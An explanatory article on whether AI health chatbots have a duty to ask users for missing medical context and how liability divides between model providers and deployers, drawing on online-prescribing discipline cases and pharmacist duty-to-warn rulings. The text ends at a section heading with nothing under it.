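# When AI systems should ask for missing context, and how liability divides between model providers and deployers

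## What is missing context, and who is behind an AI answer?

People who ask an AI system for advice often leave out facts about their situation, and sometimes the omission makes the advice dangerous. *Missing context* is an unstated fact about the user that would change the right answer. A *duty to elicit* is a legal obligation to ask for such a fact before advising or acting. Doctors have long had duties of this kind. In US law, it is largely unsettled whether the companies behind AI systems have them too, and who pays for an injury when nobody asked: the company that made the underlying model, the company that built the application, or both.

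In an invented example, a man asks a pharmacy chain's branded chat application what dose of sildenafil (Viagra) he should take. He doesn't mention that he takes nitroglycerin for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The application replies that the usual dose is 50 mg, about an hour before sex. The pharmacy chain pays another company for access to the model that wrote the reply, and did not train the model itself. For simplicity, the application sees only what the man types.

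The reply is accurate but incomplete. The FDA-approved label, *VIAGRA (sildenafil citrate) tablets, for oral use* (2017), gives the same dose for most patients. But the patient leaflet at the end of the label begins with a warning against taking the drug with nitrates, the class that includes nitroglycerin, because the combination can make blood pressure drop suddenly and cause fainting, a heart attack or a stroke. This man should therefore not take sildenafil at any dose. A more recent label for the generic drug, NuCare Pharmaceuticals' *SILDENAFIL tablets, for oral use* (2025), has the same dose and the same prohibition.

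Other unstated facts would change the answer less. According to the FDA label, a doctor should consider starting a patient over 65 on 25 mg. A patient on the HIV drug ritonavir, which raises sildenafil levels in the blood elevenfold, should take no more than 25 mg in 48 hours. Even a simple question about dose can therefore leave out several relevant facts, some much more dangerous to miss than others.

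### Three different failures

If the man had typed that he takes nitroglycerin and the application had still replied "50 mg", it would have failed to use the decisive fact. Asking more questions would not have helped him, and a lawyer could show most of what went wrong from the transcript alone.

An AI system can also be wrong about medicine itself, whatever it knows about the user. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction. In fact Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the breakdown of verapamil and can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The question named both drugs, so the error was in the pharmacology. (The test dates from 2024 or earlier. It is a good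 illustration of this kind of error and a poor guide to how often current models make it.)

The man with the nitroglycerin had a different problem from these two. The answer he got was correct for the question he typed but wrong for him. Of the three problems, only this one is a failure to elicit missing context. It is also the hardest to catch by checking answers for accuracy, because a reviewer who compared "50 mg" with the label would find no error.

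Real cases will not always be this clear. If the man adds that he gets chest pain on the stairs, he has hinted at the drug without naming it. A court might say that the application ignored a stated fact, or that it failed to follow one up. Either way, the case for asking is stronger than if he had given no clue. Medical records add another complication. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect their records, including medication lists, for ChatGPT to use. If nitroglycerin is on the connected list, the man still hasn't mentioned it, but the system could have checked. Records don't remove the need to ask, because, as OpenAI cautions, connected information may be incomplete or out of date.

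### Why users leave facts out, and how many are asking

The simplest reason people leave out context is that they don't know which facts matter. Andrew Bean, an Oxford researcher, gave NPR an example from an experiment in which volunteers took invented medical scenarios to a chatbot (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). Two volunteers described the same life-threatening condition. One mentioned the worst headache of their life, and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. Bean pointed out that doctors train to ask about symptoms that a patient may not realise are worth mentioning.

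Real conversations fit this account. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 health conversations from public datasets of chatbot use. In 55% of them the user sent only one message, and so never supplied any context it lacked. Many users had also settled on a treatment before they asked. Roughly 23% of the messages about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for a particular condition. When two clinicians reviewed 75 of these, they agreed that 18 concerned an inappropriate treatment. The man similarly assumes that he should take sildenafil and asks only how much. However, the dataset is English-only, some of the chats are years old, and people who know that their words will go into a public dataset may disclose less than they otherwise would.

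Some users know that a fact matters but would rather not share it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Among those who use chatbots for health, 26% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Patients also hold back from doctors. Etkin and Joralemon cite a review of studies in which patients told their clinicians about herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, often because the clinician had not asked.

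Many people ask AI about their health, and the number is growing. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice (29% about physical health and 16% about mental health, with some overlap). About 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments for a physical problem, the category closest to the man's question. In a second poll that May, KFF (2026) found 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Kikuchi and colleagues asked instead whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, and 34% said they did. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, on topics ranging from lab results to exercise routines. None of these figures measures how often users leave out something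 dangerous, but even a very low rate would involve many people.

### The chain from model to patient

At least two companies help produce the man's answer. The *model provider* trains a *foundation model*, a general AI model that can support many different applications, and supplies it to others. The *deployer*, here the pharmacy chain, builds an application on the model and offers it to users. The deployer usually also writes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions to the model that users don't normally see. The pharmacy chain could use the system prompt to tell the model to ask about heart medicines before discussing sildenafil. The model provider could also train the model to ask such questions without being told to.

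Arrangements like this exist. Google Cloud (2026) announced in March that its technology would power Health100, a consumer health platform from a subsidiary of CVS Health, the pharmacy and insurance group. CVS Health lists Google's Gemini models among the technologies behind it. As of July, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026), CVS planned to try the assistant on a small group of customers before widening access later in the year. The two companies had not disclosed the terms of their arrangement, so an outsider could not tell which of them had agreed to bear the cost of a bad answer. (The man's application is not meant as a portrait of Health100.)

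One company can also be both the model provider and the deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and itself offers the health feature to the public, so an injured user doesn't have to work out which of two companies should have made the system ask. OpenAI lists getting ChatGPT to "ask for missing context" among its continuing improvements, so at least one large provider already treats asking as part of a good answer. That is a product goal, though, and doesn't mean the law requires it.

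Sometimes a clinician is part of the chain too. Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that works behind a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's record system, from AI that advises patients directly. A clinician has a chance to notice the nitroglycerin before any advice reaches the patient, but when AI advises the patient directly, there may be no one with medical training involved. In the KFF poll from March, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while about four in ten did not. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them.

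A clinician may have been involved in the man's own case, because sildenafil is a prescription drug in the United States. If he has a prescription, a prescriber and a pharmacist each had an earlier chance to ask about nitrates, and the companies will want to blame them. If he got the tablets from a friend, the application may have been the only source he consulted.

### What the man would have to prove

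*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. State law governs it and the details vary, but the injured person generally has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to the person who was hurt. The man can argue that a pharmacy chain that invites questions about medicines owes care to the people who ask them. He will find it harder to argue this about a model provider he has never dealt with.

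A defendant breaches the duty by falling short of the *standard of care*, the level of care the law requires of someone in its position. The dispute here is whether a reasonable company would have had its application ask about nitrates before naming a dose. Etkin and Joralemon explain that malpractice law compares what a doctor did with what a careful colleague in the same specialty would have done in that situation, including the questions the colleague would have asked the patient. A chat application has no specialty, and it isn't obvious whom to compare it with.

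Causation is difficult to prove when the complaint is that nobody asked a question. The man has to show that, if asked, he would have answered truthfully and then not taken the tablet. If embarrassment would have led him to deny taking anything, the failure to ask did not cause his heart attack. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, which is easy to show here because the leaflet describes it.

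Damage is the injury itself. If he takes the tablet and nothing happens, he has no negligence claim, however bad the answer was.

Product liability offers two other possible claims. A *design defect* is a flaw in how a product was planned, and the injured person usually shows it by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. The man would point to an application that asks one question about heart medicines before it gives a dose. *Failure to warn* is liability for not giving adequate notice of a product's risks, and he would argue that the reply named a dose without mentioning nitrates. Under *strict product liability* he would not, in principle, have to prove carelessness, although in many states the tests for both claims still consider reasonableness. Both claims also require a chat application to count as a product, and US courts are still deciding whether it does.

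Warning and asking are different remedies. If the reply had ended with "never take this with nitrates", the failure-to-warn claim would look weak, but the design claim might survive. The warning only works if the man knows that his nitroglycerin is a nitrate, whereas he could say what he takes for his heart without knowing that.

### Why compare with prescribing

Prescribing law has dealt for decades with advice given to strangers based on incomplete facts. Some doctors have prescribed to people they knew only from an online questionnaire. Pharmacists fill prescriptions without seeing the patient's full history. Drug makers never meet the patient, and under the *learned intermediary rule* they can satisfy their duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber. Courts and regulators have had to decide what doctors, pharmacists and drug makers must each ask, check or pass on.

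This field also has written lists of many of the questions. The sildenafil leaflet lists fourteen items of medical history that a patient should report, from a past stroke to kidney problems, plus a catch-all for anything else and a separate list of medicines. Clinicians already have something very close to a duty to elicit this information. Etkin and Joralemon note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to find out every substance a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies.

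The comparison is weak in one respect, because a prescriber decides whether the patient gets the drug, while the application in the example only produces text about it. Its deployer can argue that it offers general information, much as a medical website does. Etkin and Joralemon answer a similar objection by noting that a chatbot fits its reply to the user's own words, which makes the reply look like personal medical advice. They also cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from a physician's. A chat application could also have asked the man about his medicines before it gave a dose, whereas a web page or leaflet can only tell him to report them to somebody else.

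## What must doctors ask before prescribing remotely?

In the late 1990s, websites began selling prescription drugs to people without a prescription. The customer filled in an online form, a doctor in another state approved the order, and a pharmacy mailed the tablets. Viagra (sildenafil) was one of the main products. American medical boards and courts therefore have more than two decades of experience with people who order sildenafil from a doctor who doesn't know them and leave out information.

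Most of the rulings on online questionnaires are disciplinary. They are good evidence of the standard of care for prescribing, but they don't by themselves give anyone a right to compensation. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence without showing that a patient was injured, while a patient or family suing for damages has to prove that carelessness caused an injury. A prosecutor has to prove a defined crime, which may have little to do with the quality of the care.

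### Ancier's 180,000 prescriptions

In *Ancier v. Department of Health* (2007), the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the state medical commission's decision to revoke Stephen Ancier's medical licence. Ancier lived in New Jersey and reviewed about 200,000 drug requests for several internet companies between 2001 and 2004. He issued 180,000 prescriptions, mostly for Viagra and generic sildenafil, without examining or interviewing any of the patients. The companies paid him for each request whether or not he approved it.

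He asked customers only one question about their medical history: "Is there anything in your medical history that you consider to be relevant?" This left patients to decide which facts mattered. A man with angina could answer no in good faith if he thought it concerned only his cardiologist. Customers also had to confirm that a doctor had recently examined them, that they had used the drug before, and that their doctor had told them to use it. But they could complete this statement without reading it, so completing it was poor evidence that any of it was true.

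The commission heard from two people who had ordered weight-loss drugs. One of them, whom the court calls Patient Two, answered nine questions to get Xenical. The last was about his specific medical reason for ordering, with a note that the doctor had to know the exact nature of his problem. He wrote "Need Xenical", and the drug arrived the next day. He had also given his weight as 195 pounds, which was outside the range for which the drug is appropriate. Better questions alone would not have solved the problem, because Ancier prescribed the drug even though the form had already brought out at least one decisive fact.

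Customers received printed sheets with the drugs, covering side effects and contraindications (reasons not to take a drug) and always including advice to consult a health professional first. These warnings did not prevent the loss of Ancier's licence.

On appeal Ancier accepted that his conduct fell below the standard of care. He argued that it had not put patients at unreasonable risk, and he relied on two doctors who had testified that internet prescribing was safer than the ordinary kind. Henry Jones put adverse drug reactions at 5 to 24% of cases in offices and hospitals, and at under 1% in his own internet practice. Miles Jones said that no other group of doctors could match one death in 270,000 prescriptions. He had reached that total by adding Ancier's 200,000 to 20,000 of Henry Jones's and 50,000 of his own. (The 200,000 seems to be Ancier's requests, of which he had approved 180,000.)

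The commission was entitled to believe the state's expert instead, but the court also explained what was wrong with Henry Jones's numbers. Jones had emailed 16,551 surveys to customers who held 19,132 prescriptions between them, and got 951 replies. He then divided the reported reactions by the total number of prescriptions, which assumed that nobody who hadn't replied had had a reaction. One percent of 19,132 prescriptions is about 191 reactions, which is 20% of the 951 replies and near the top of the range he gave for offices and hospitals. The 20% figure wouldn't be reliable either, since people who have had a bad reaction may be more or less likely to answer a survey. Jones had also compared his customers with patients on every sort of drug, including chemotherapy. He eventually conceded that his calculations were not accurate.

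### The four risks, and which of them a question can reduce

The Washington Court of Appeals named four risks in Ancier's procedure: failing to diagnose a condition for which the drug was appropriate, missing contraindications, missing deceit by the applicant, and failing to monitor the patient's response. Better questions would reduce some of these risks much more than others.

Questions would help most with contraindications. The state's expert, a Washington physician named Leslie Enzian, gave the example of combining Viagra with nitroglycerin, which a direct question about heart medicines would usually reveal. But a patient can't report an undiagnosed condition. Enzian also discussed terbinafine, a drug for nail infections that can damage the liver, particularly in people with hepatitis C. Many people with hepatitis C have no symptoms, so a doctor needs a blood test to find it. Questions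 are similarly limited in diagnosis, because a patient can describe a symptom without knowing its cause.

Patients may also lie. Enzian thought that many customers would order online because their own doctor had refused them the drug. Asking such customers more questions gives them more to lie about, but it also gives the doctor more answers to compare. Miles Jones said that doctors should compare them because a quarter of patients lie. Monitoring patients requires someone to ask again later. Ancier's customers received emails suggesting refills, but he approved the refills without requiring any new information.

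Ancier also argued that he hadn't put the two patients at risk, because they had ordered the drugs with no intention of taking them. The court held that the test is objective, and that a doctor who sends a drug to someone's home creates a risk that the person will take it, whatever the person intended when ordering. This reasoning is sound for a licensing case, where the purpose is to protect the public, but not for a suit for damages.

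### Doctors who asked more

By the time of Ancier's hearing, Miles Jones had lost 19 of his 20 state licences, and his appeal against one of those revocations had reached the North Dakota Supreme Court in *Jones v. N.D. State Board of Medical Examiners* (2005). His website used a long, detailed questionnaire, which company staff screened before he saw it. At first he telephoned most applicants, but he later decided that the forms usually gave him enough information, and he rarely called after that.

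Jones had approved 15,000 prescriptions in 2002, and he testified that internet work took up 5% of his practice. The board calculated that even if he had worked 80 hours a week all year, he would have spent only 208 hours on the website. That works out to 72 prescriptions an hour, or 50 seconds to read each questionnaire. His patients had supplied much more information than Ancier's, but he can't have given it much thought.

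The board accepted that a doctor might be able to prescribe properly over the internet with adequate safeguards. It found that Jones had none, and that the board didn't need to show actual harm. The court upheld the finding of misconduct and sent the case back only because the board had revoked his licence without explaining why it rejected a hearing officer's proposal of a fine, a censure and a warning.

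Deborah Golob worked at a pharmacy in Tempe, Arizona, and was paid a salary by a company called Secure Medical. She wrote more than 9,000 prescriptions in a little over four months. When a questionnaire left her unsure, she sometimes had an operator ask the customer more questions online or by telephone. The Arizona Court of Appeals held in *Golob v. Arizona Medical Bd. of State* (2008) that this was not enough. The state's statute required a physical examination or a previously established doctor-patient relationship, and a relationship that began with the questionnaire did not count as previously established.

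Much of the case against Golob came from her own admissions. She had prescribed tramadol, a painkiller, to a man with pain in his knee and lower leg, and she admitted that the standard of care required her to examine him for an infected joint. She asked men who wanted erectile dysfunction drugs whether they had seen a doctor in the past two years, although she recognised that the problem could involve early prostate cancer. She had to take customers' answers "on face value". The board censured her, put her on probation for five years and imposed a $10,000 penalty. It also ordered a suspension of up to a year, which she could avoid by taking twenty hours of ethics courses.

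According to California Healthline's *California Physician May Lose Medical License over Allegations of Illegal Prescriptions*, Steven Opsahl, a California doctor, interviewed patients by telephone after they had found his name through a website, which allegedly paid him $60 for each consultation. California law required a "good faith" examination before prescribing. The state's medical board revoked his licence in 2003, in a decision quoted in the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Robert Raymond Reppy, D.O.; Decision and Order* (2011). The board held that a medical history, a review of records, a questionnaire and a telephone call were not enough, even together, and that the doctor also had to examine the patient physically.

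Robert Reppy, the subject of the federal decision, wrote about 5,000 prescriptions a year for controlled substances, which federal law restricts because people may misuse them. His patients were ordering opioids and sedatives. He spoke to them by telephone and had access to medical records, but the patients supplied those records themselves. He rarely contacted the doctors who had written them, and he couldn't tell whether the person on the telephone was the person in the file. The agency revoked his registration to prescribe controlled substances.

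From case to case, the doctors collected more information but still lost. The complaint shifted from what they had asked to whether they could rely on the answers. Doubting the answers makes sense for opioids, because some buyers have a strong reason to lie, but it makes less sense for the man with nitroglycerin. He may be embarrassed, but he isn't trying to get around a doctor's refusal, and a physical examination could easily miss a drug that one question would have revealed. The boards usually wanted much more than questions, which complicates citing these cases to show that a single further question was required.

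### The McKay case: one death, two proceedings

In June 2005 John McKay, a 19-year-old Stanford student, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from an overseas website. The California Court of Appeal traced the order in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007). It went to JRB Health Solutions, a Florida-based company, which passed it to Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Colorado. His Colorado licence covered only research and independent medical examinations, according to state investigators. He approved the prescription without contacting McKay, and a Mississippi pharmacy mailed the capsules. McKay died by suicide about two months after ordering them.

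Unlike Ancier's single open question, the form covered some of the relevant topics. McKay reported moderate depression and a major attention deficit, and stated that he was not suicidal. He also reported no current medical conditions and no relevant medical history. These answers don't fit together well, since moderate depression is itself a medical condition. A doctor who had spoken to him could have asked how long he had felt that way, whether anyone was treating him, and whether he had ever thought of harming himself. The form did ask the last question in a sense, but only weakly, through a statement that customers have to agree to in order to buy the drug.

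In the criminal case, Hageseth was charged with practising medicine in California without a California licence, which would have been an offence however thoroughly he had interviewed McKay. On appeal, the court held that the state could try him even though he had done everything from Colorado. He pleaded no contest in February 2009, as UPI (2009) reported, and a judge sentenced him to nine months in jail and three years' probation.

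The criminal charge, too, depended little on whether the drug caused McKay's death. Hageseth's lawyer said the drug had not been found to be related to the death, according to The Almanac's *Doctor sentenced for internet prescription* (2009). UPI reported that McKay had only non-lethal traces of it in his system. Both points would have been central in a civil suit, although the family could also have argued that a proper interview would have uncovered the danger and got their son help, whether or not the drug contributed to his death.

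McKay's parents sued. Drug Topics' *Parents sue on-line pharmacy over teen suicide* (2006) lists the website, the doctor and the pharmacy as defendants to claims of negligence and wrongful death. FindLaw adds that JRB was a defendant and that the suit was in federal court in Northern California. The suit named nearly everyone involved from order to delivery, much as a claim over an AI system's advice might name both the model provider and the deployer. News reports of Hageseth's plea and sentence don't mention how the suit ended, and a filed claim doesn't establish that he was negligent.

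### Suits for compensation

Few civil rulings address what a remote prescriber must ask. The Hospitalist's *Understand the legal implications of telehealth medicine*, a legal overview for doctors, describes prescribing as one of the few telemedicine issues that courts have addressed, but its example appears to be a disciplinary case. Many malpractice claims settle without a ruling.

One Virginia settlement closely matches the fourth of Ancier's risks. A mental health provider prescribed powerful psychoactive drugs to a young patient by telemedicine (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). The provider left a large practice to set up alone and went on prescribing, but for months did not see or speak to the patient and only emailed periodically. The patient died by suicide. The family's wrongful death claim settled at mediation in November 2025 for $775,000. The defendant had argued that suicide is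 a common-law crime in Virginia and that nobody can recover damages for a criminal act. That argument did not address whether the provider should have asked how the patient was doing, and no court decided that question, though the size of the payment suggests that the defendant saw a real chance of losing.

The family of Luke Tyler, a university freshman, is suing the telehealth company Hims & Hers in Washington State. *Hims*, by the family's lawyers at The Fierberg National Law Group, alleges that a provider prescribed him an antidepressant less than an hour after the company targeted him with an Instagram advertisement. It also alleges that he had disclosed a history of undiagnosed depression and "bad self-harm habits", and that the provider didn't speak to him then or when doubling the dose a month later. He died by suicide in January 2023. The suit also blames hazing by his fraternity,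 so causation will be hard to determine.

If the allegations are true, Tyler had given more than a hint of the decisive fact, and the complaint is that nobody followed it up.

In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against five individual defendants before trial (Adlin, 2026, *Hims & Hers Providers Can't Duck Suit Over Student's Suicide*). A month later the judge indicated that he would remove the corporate negligence claims and one online pharmacy from the case (Riley, 2026, *Telehealth Co. Hims Likely To Get Suicide Suit Trimmed*). Neither step decides whether anyone was negligent, but so far the individual clinicians have had less success getting out of the case than the business that, according to the family, built the process they worked in.

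A remote doctor could be disciplined for having no doctor-patient relationship and still owe the patient reasonable care under civil law. Golob cited earlier civil decisions in which doctors owed a duty to people they had no traditional relationship with. One was a radiologist who evaluated a job applicant's tuberculosis screening, and another was a cardiologist whom an emergency doctor had consulted informally about a patient. The Arizona Court of Appeals found these cases irrelevant to her licence, because giving advice can create a duty without creating the prior relationship that the statute required. But an injured patient could cite them against a doctor who argues that there was no relationship and therefore no duty of care.

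### From "examine in person" to "meet the same standard"

The early rules were mostly about physical presence. In Reppy's case, the Drug Enforcement Administration reviewed them state by state to rebut his claim that internet prescribing had been a "gray area" in 2002. North Carolina's medical board stated in November 1999 that it was inappropriate to prescribe to someone the prescriber had not personally examined, except in a few situations such as covering for a colleague. Texas, Alabama, Mississippi, Louisiana and others soon issued similar rules or statements. The Washington Medical Quality Assurance Commission's *Policy Statement* (2001) treated prescribing solely on the basis of electronic communication over the internet as unprofessional conduct. That policy had been in force since October 2000, before most of the prescribing for which Ancier lost his licence.

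The other approach, which is nearly as old, is to require online treatment to meet "the same standards of appropriate practice" as face-to-face treatment. That wording comes from model guidelines by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which the same federal decision quotes and which Reppy said he had read. New York's board took the same position in December 2003. At the time, the two approaches led to much the same result, because ordinary face-to-face practice included an examination, which a web form couldn't provide.

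Video lets a doctor examine a patient without meeting in person. If the doctor can see a rash on a screen and ask the patient about it, requiring an office visit may add very little. When the North Dakota Legislature considered a telemedicine bill in 2019, one senator described the requirement under discussion as video comparable to the evaluation. The resulting law holds doctors to the same standard of care whether they practise in person or remotely, and a static online questionnaire alone does not meet that standard. This is close to what the state's board had suggested in Jones's case, which was to allow online prescribing with safeguards. Arizona has also amended the clause that Golob broke, so that a doctor can carry out the examination by telehealth if the evaluation suits the patient and the condition.

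The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, took a similar position when it updated its guidance for online pharmacies in February 2025. For higher-risk medicines, the prescriber can't rely on a questionnaire alone and must verify the patient's answers through a two-way conversation, the patient's clinical records or the patient's own doctor. For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber must also independently check the patient's weight, height or body mass index. That rule would have required someone to check the 195-pound figure for Patient Two.

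The in-person requirement lasted longest in US federal law on controlled substances. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires practitioners to evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet, with some exceptions for telemedicine. The act doesn't cover sildenafil, which is not a controlled substance. During the Covid-19 emergency, federal authorities let practitioners prescribe controlled substances without the in-person evaluation, and they have repeatedly extended that permission since.

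Done Global, a telehealth company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), grew large in that period. Patients paid a monthly fee, and their prescriptions refilled automatically. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody. According to the Justice Department's account in Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison*, the company used its technology, pay structure and clinical protocols to unlawfully distribute more than 37 million pills of the stimulant Adderall. Brody received a two-year sentence and a $1 million fine.

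Done's offences went well beyond a failure to ask. The IRS describes false diagnoses and says the company distributed Adderall even after being warned that patients had psychosis, bipolar disorder or other conditions that stimulants made worse. The case also shows that executives, not only the doctor who signs the prescription, can go to prison for how a prescribing system works. But these were intentional crimes, so we can infer little from the convictions about a company that carelessly leaves out a question.

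### Utah lets the software prescribe

In all of these cases, a human prescriber was at least nominally responsible for each decision. Utah has begun to test prescribing without one. Under a state-approved pilot, an AI system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A second pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described its terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

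When a system renews a prescription, it mainly needs to find out what has changed, such as a new medicine, a new symptom or a pregnancy, because a clinician has normally already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Ancier did not ask about such changes when he approved refills. A system that issues a first prescription has to take the history from the beginning, and it has no earlier clinician's decision to rely on.

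Utah limits what Nolla's system can get wrong by letting it prescribe only from a short list of topical acne treatments. Drugs applied to the skin generally have fewer dangerous interactions than drugs that circulate through the whole body, so fewer unstated facts can make a reasonable prescription dangerous. Ancier, by contrast, prescribed all 53 drugs on one website, including sleeping pills and painkillers, and used the same open question about medical history.

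Physician oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it only in the first stage. At any stage, a doctor who checks only whether the treatment fits the patient's recorded answers will pass a prescription that is wrong because of something the system never asked. To catch that mistake, the doctor has to look for questions the system should have asked, and Jones's 50 seconds a patient wouldn't leave much time for that.

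## When must pharmacists warn, check or ask?

A pharmacist is usually the last professional to see a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and sometimes knows things the prescriber doesn't, such as what another doctor has ordered for the same patient. American courts have argued for decades about when a pharmacist must act on such knowledge. They have said much less about whether a pharmacist must ask for missing facts. Asking would help a man who never mentions his nitroglycerin.

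### Filling the prescription as written

Under the traditional rule, a pharmacist who accurately fills a valid prescription has no duty to warn the patient about the drug's risks. The Alabama Supreme Court adopted this rule in a case about Lindane lotion, a treatment for scabies. A doctor prescribed the lotion to Alan Adams and a different treatment to his pregnant wife, Judith Walls. When hers didn't work, the doctor told her to use her husband's. Her daughter was born with many medical conditions, which Walls blamed on the lotion.

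Justice Johnstone (2004), in *Walls v. Alpharma USPD, Inc*, held that the pharmacy had no duty to warn the plaintiff or anyone else. The decision applied the learned intermediary rule as a pharmacist's defence, on the view that only the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, so a pharmacist who adds warnings intrudes on a judgment that the doctor has already made. The court made an exception where the prescription, a statute or a regulation expressly requires a warning.

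The pharmacist could have discovered the danger only by asking who else might use the lotion, and at that point probably nobody else planned to use it.

The rule can defeat a large claim. An Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages in a suit that blamed a man's death partly on a hospital pharmacist's negligence. In *Springhill Hospitals, Inc. v. Larrimore*, Justice See (2008) held that, under the rule, the hospital was not liable for anything the pharmacist had done wrong.

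### Errors on the face of the prescription

In 1986, a Pennsylvania court had taken a different view of the pharmacist's job. Patricia Riff's doctor prescribed Cafergot suppositories for migraine with instructions to insert one every four hours, but he left out the maximum of two per attack and five a week. The pharmacy copied his instructions onto the label. During one headache that lasted up to four days, Riff followed the label and used 15 to 17. After another headache that summer, doctors told her that she would probably die, and later that she would probably lose her leg. She kept the leg, but her foot never recovered.

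In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy*, the pharmacy argued that its function was to supply the drug. Judge Kelly (1986) replied that a pharmacist is more than a "shipping clerk" and upheld the verdict against the pharmacy. The jury had found the pharmacy more negligent than the doctor, and the court refused to let the pharmacy pass its share of the loss to him.

Of the leading pharmacy cases, this one comes closest to requiring pharmacists to ask a question. Expert witnesses testified that a pharmacist who receives such a prescription should either find out whether the patient knows the limit or call the doctor. But any pharmacist who read the prescription could see the gap, and the question concerned what Riff knew about the drug, not her medical history. The holding covers "obvious inadequacies" on the face of the prescription. A prescription for 50 mg of sildenafil has none, even if the patient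 also takes nitroglycerin, which is dangerous to combine with it.

### Facts already on file

Heidi Happel had filled about six prescriptions at a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois. Each time, staff asked about drug allergies, and she said she was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. In August 1993 her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with aspirin allergies should not take. The doctor knew about her allergies but not about that danger, while Wal-Mart knew about both. When her husband collected the drug, a worker asked him about her allergies, and he gave the same answer. Nobody warned him, and within hours she was in an emergency room with anaphylactic shock.

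In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court weighed four factors to decide whether Wal-Mart owed a duty to warn: the foreseeability of the injury, its likelihood, the burden of the duty, and the consequences of imposing it. Wal-Mart's knowledge made the injury foreseeable and likely. The burden was a telephone call to the doctor or a word to the patient, and one of the pharmacists testified that she already made such calls once or twice a month. On the fourth factor, the court stressed that Wal-Mart only had to pass on what it already knew and was not being asked "to learn the customer's condition".

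So the court found a duty it called "narrow", which applies when a pharmacy has information about a patient's allergies and knows that the prescribed drug is unsafe for that patient. It left breach and causation for trial. The same four factors might also support a duty to ask, since asking takes little effort, but the court found this duty partly because the pharmacy did not need to ask anything.

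Wal-Mart warned that pharmacies would respond by no longer asking about allergies. The court answered that customers who are asked about allergies expect the pharmacy to use their answers, and that a pharmacy that "chooses" to collect the information must act on it. The word "chooses" implies that a pharmacy is free not to ask. A company that runs a chat application could draw an unfortunate lesson from this, because an injured person has a better claim under *Happel* if the application asked about heart medicines and mishandled the answer than if it never asked.

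*Happel* may still help the man with nitroglycerin if he fills all his prescriptions at the chain whose chat application he consulted. The chain's pharmacy computer would then list the nitroglycerin, although the application has no access to that record. The decision in *Happel* depended on what the pharmacy knew, and a court might hold that the chain can't avoid liability by keeping its records from its own application. The chain would answer that nobody was filling a prescription when he asked.

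Helen Klasch's case in Nevada also involved an allergy on file, but both her doctor and her pharmacy asked her about it. Her doctor's chart read "Sulfa?". Before prescribing Bactrim, a sulfa-based antibiotic, for an infection, he asked how sure she was of the allergy, and she played it down. Walgreens' computer then flagged the prescription, and an employee called Klasch, who reportedly said she had taken Bactrim before without a reaction. The pharmacist overrode the flag. Klasch developed a severe skin reaction and died.

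Justice Parraguirre (2011), in *Klasch v. Walgreen Co*, followed *Happel*. A Nevada pharmacist has no duty to warn of a drug's general risks, but one who knows of a risk specific to the customer must take reasonable care to warn the customer or notify the doctor. The court left for trial whether the telephone call was enough, and Klasch's children argued that it hadn't conveyed how dangerous the drug could be for her. The case also shows that the right question may not elicit accurate information, because two people asked it and Klasch gave both a reassuring answer that turned out to be wrong. She might have answered more carefully if she had known that the reaction could kill her.

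Both cases therefore support a duty to use known facts, but neither decides whether a pharmacist is liable when the file is empty because nobody asked. The Utah Supreme Court took the same approach in *Jensen v. Walgreen Co* (October 2025). Steven Jensen had taken the opioid oxycodone for years, and Walgreens knew it. A pharmacist overrode a computer warning and gave him clonazepam, a sedative that can dangerously slow breathing when taken with opioids. He died less than thirty-six hours later. The court held that pharmacists need not warn of general risks but owe ordinary professional care when they have information about a patient-specific risk or when the prescription contains an obvious error.

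Causation will be harder for Jensen's family. His doctor, who knew about the oxycodone, testified that he would have told the pharmacist to fill the prescription anyway. Yeary (2025), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, suggests that such testimony should end a case against a pharmacy, as it does in claims against drug makers. But a pharmacist can also warn the patient. Jensen's wife testified that he would have told her about any warning, and the court left causation for trial because the facts were sufficiently disputed.

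### Patterns that call for a telephone call

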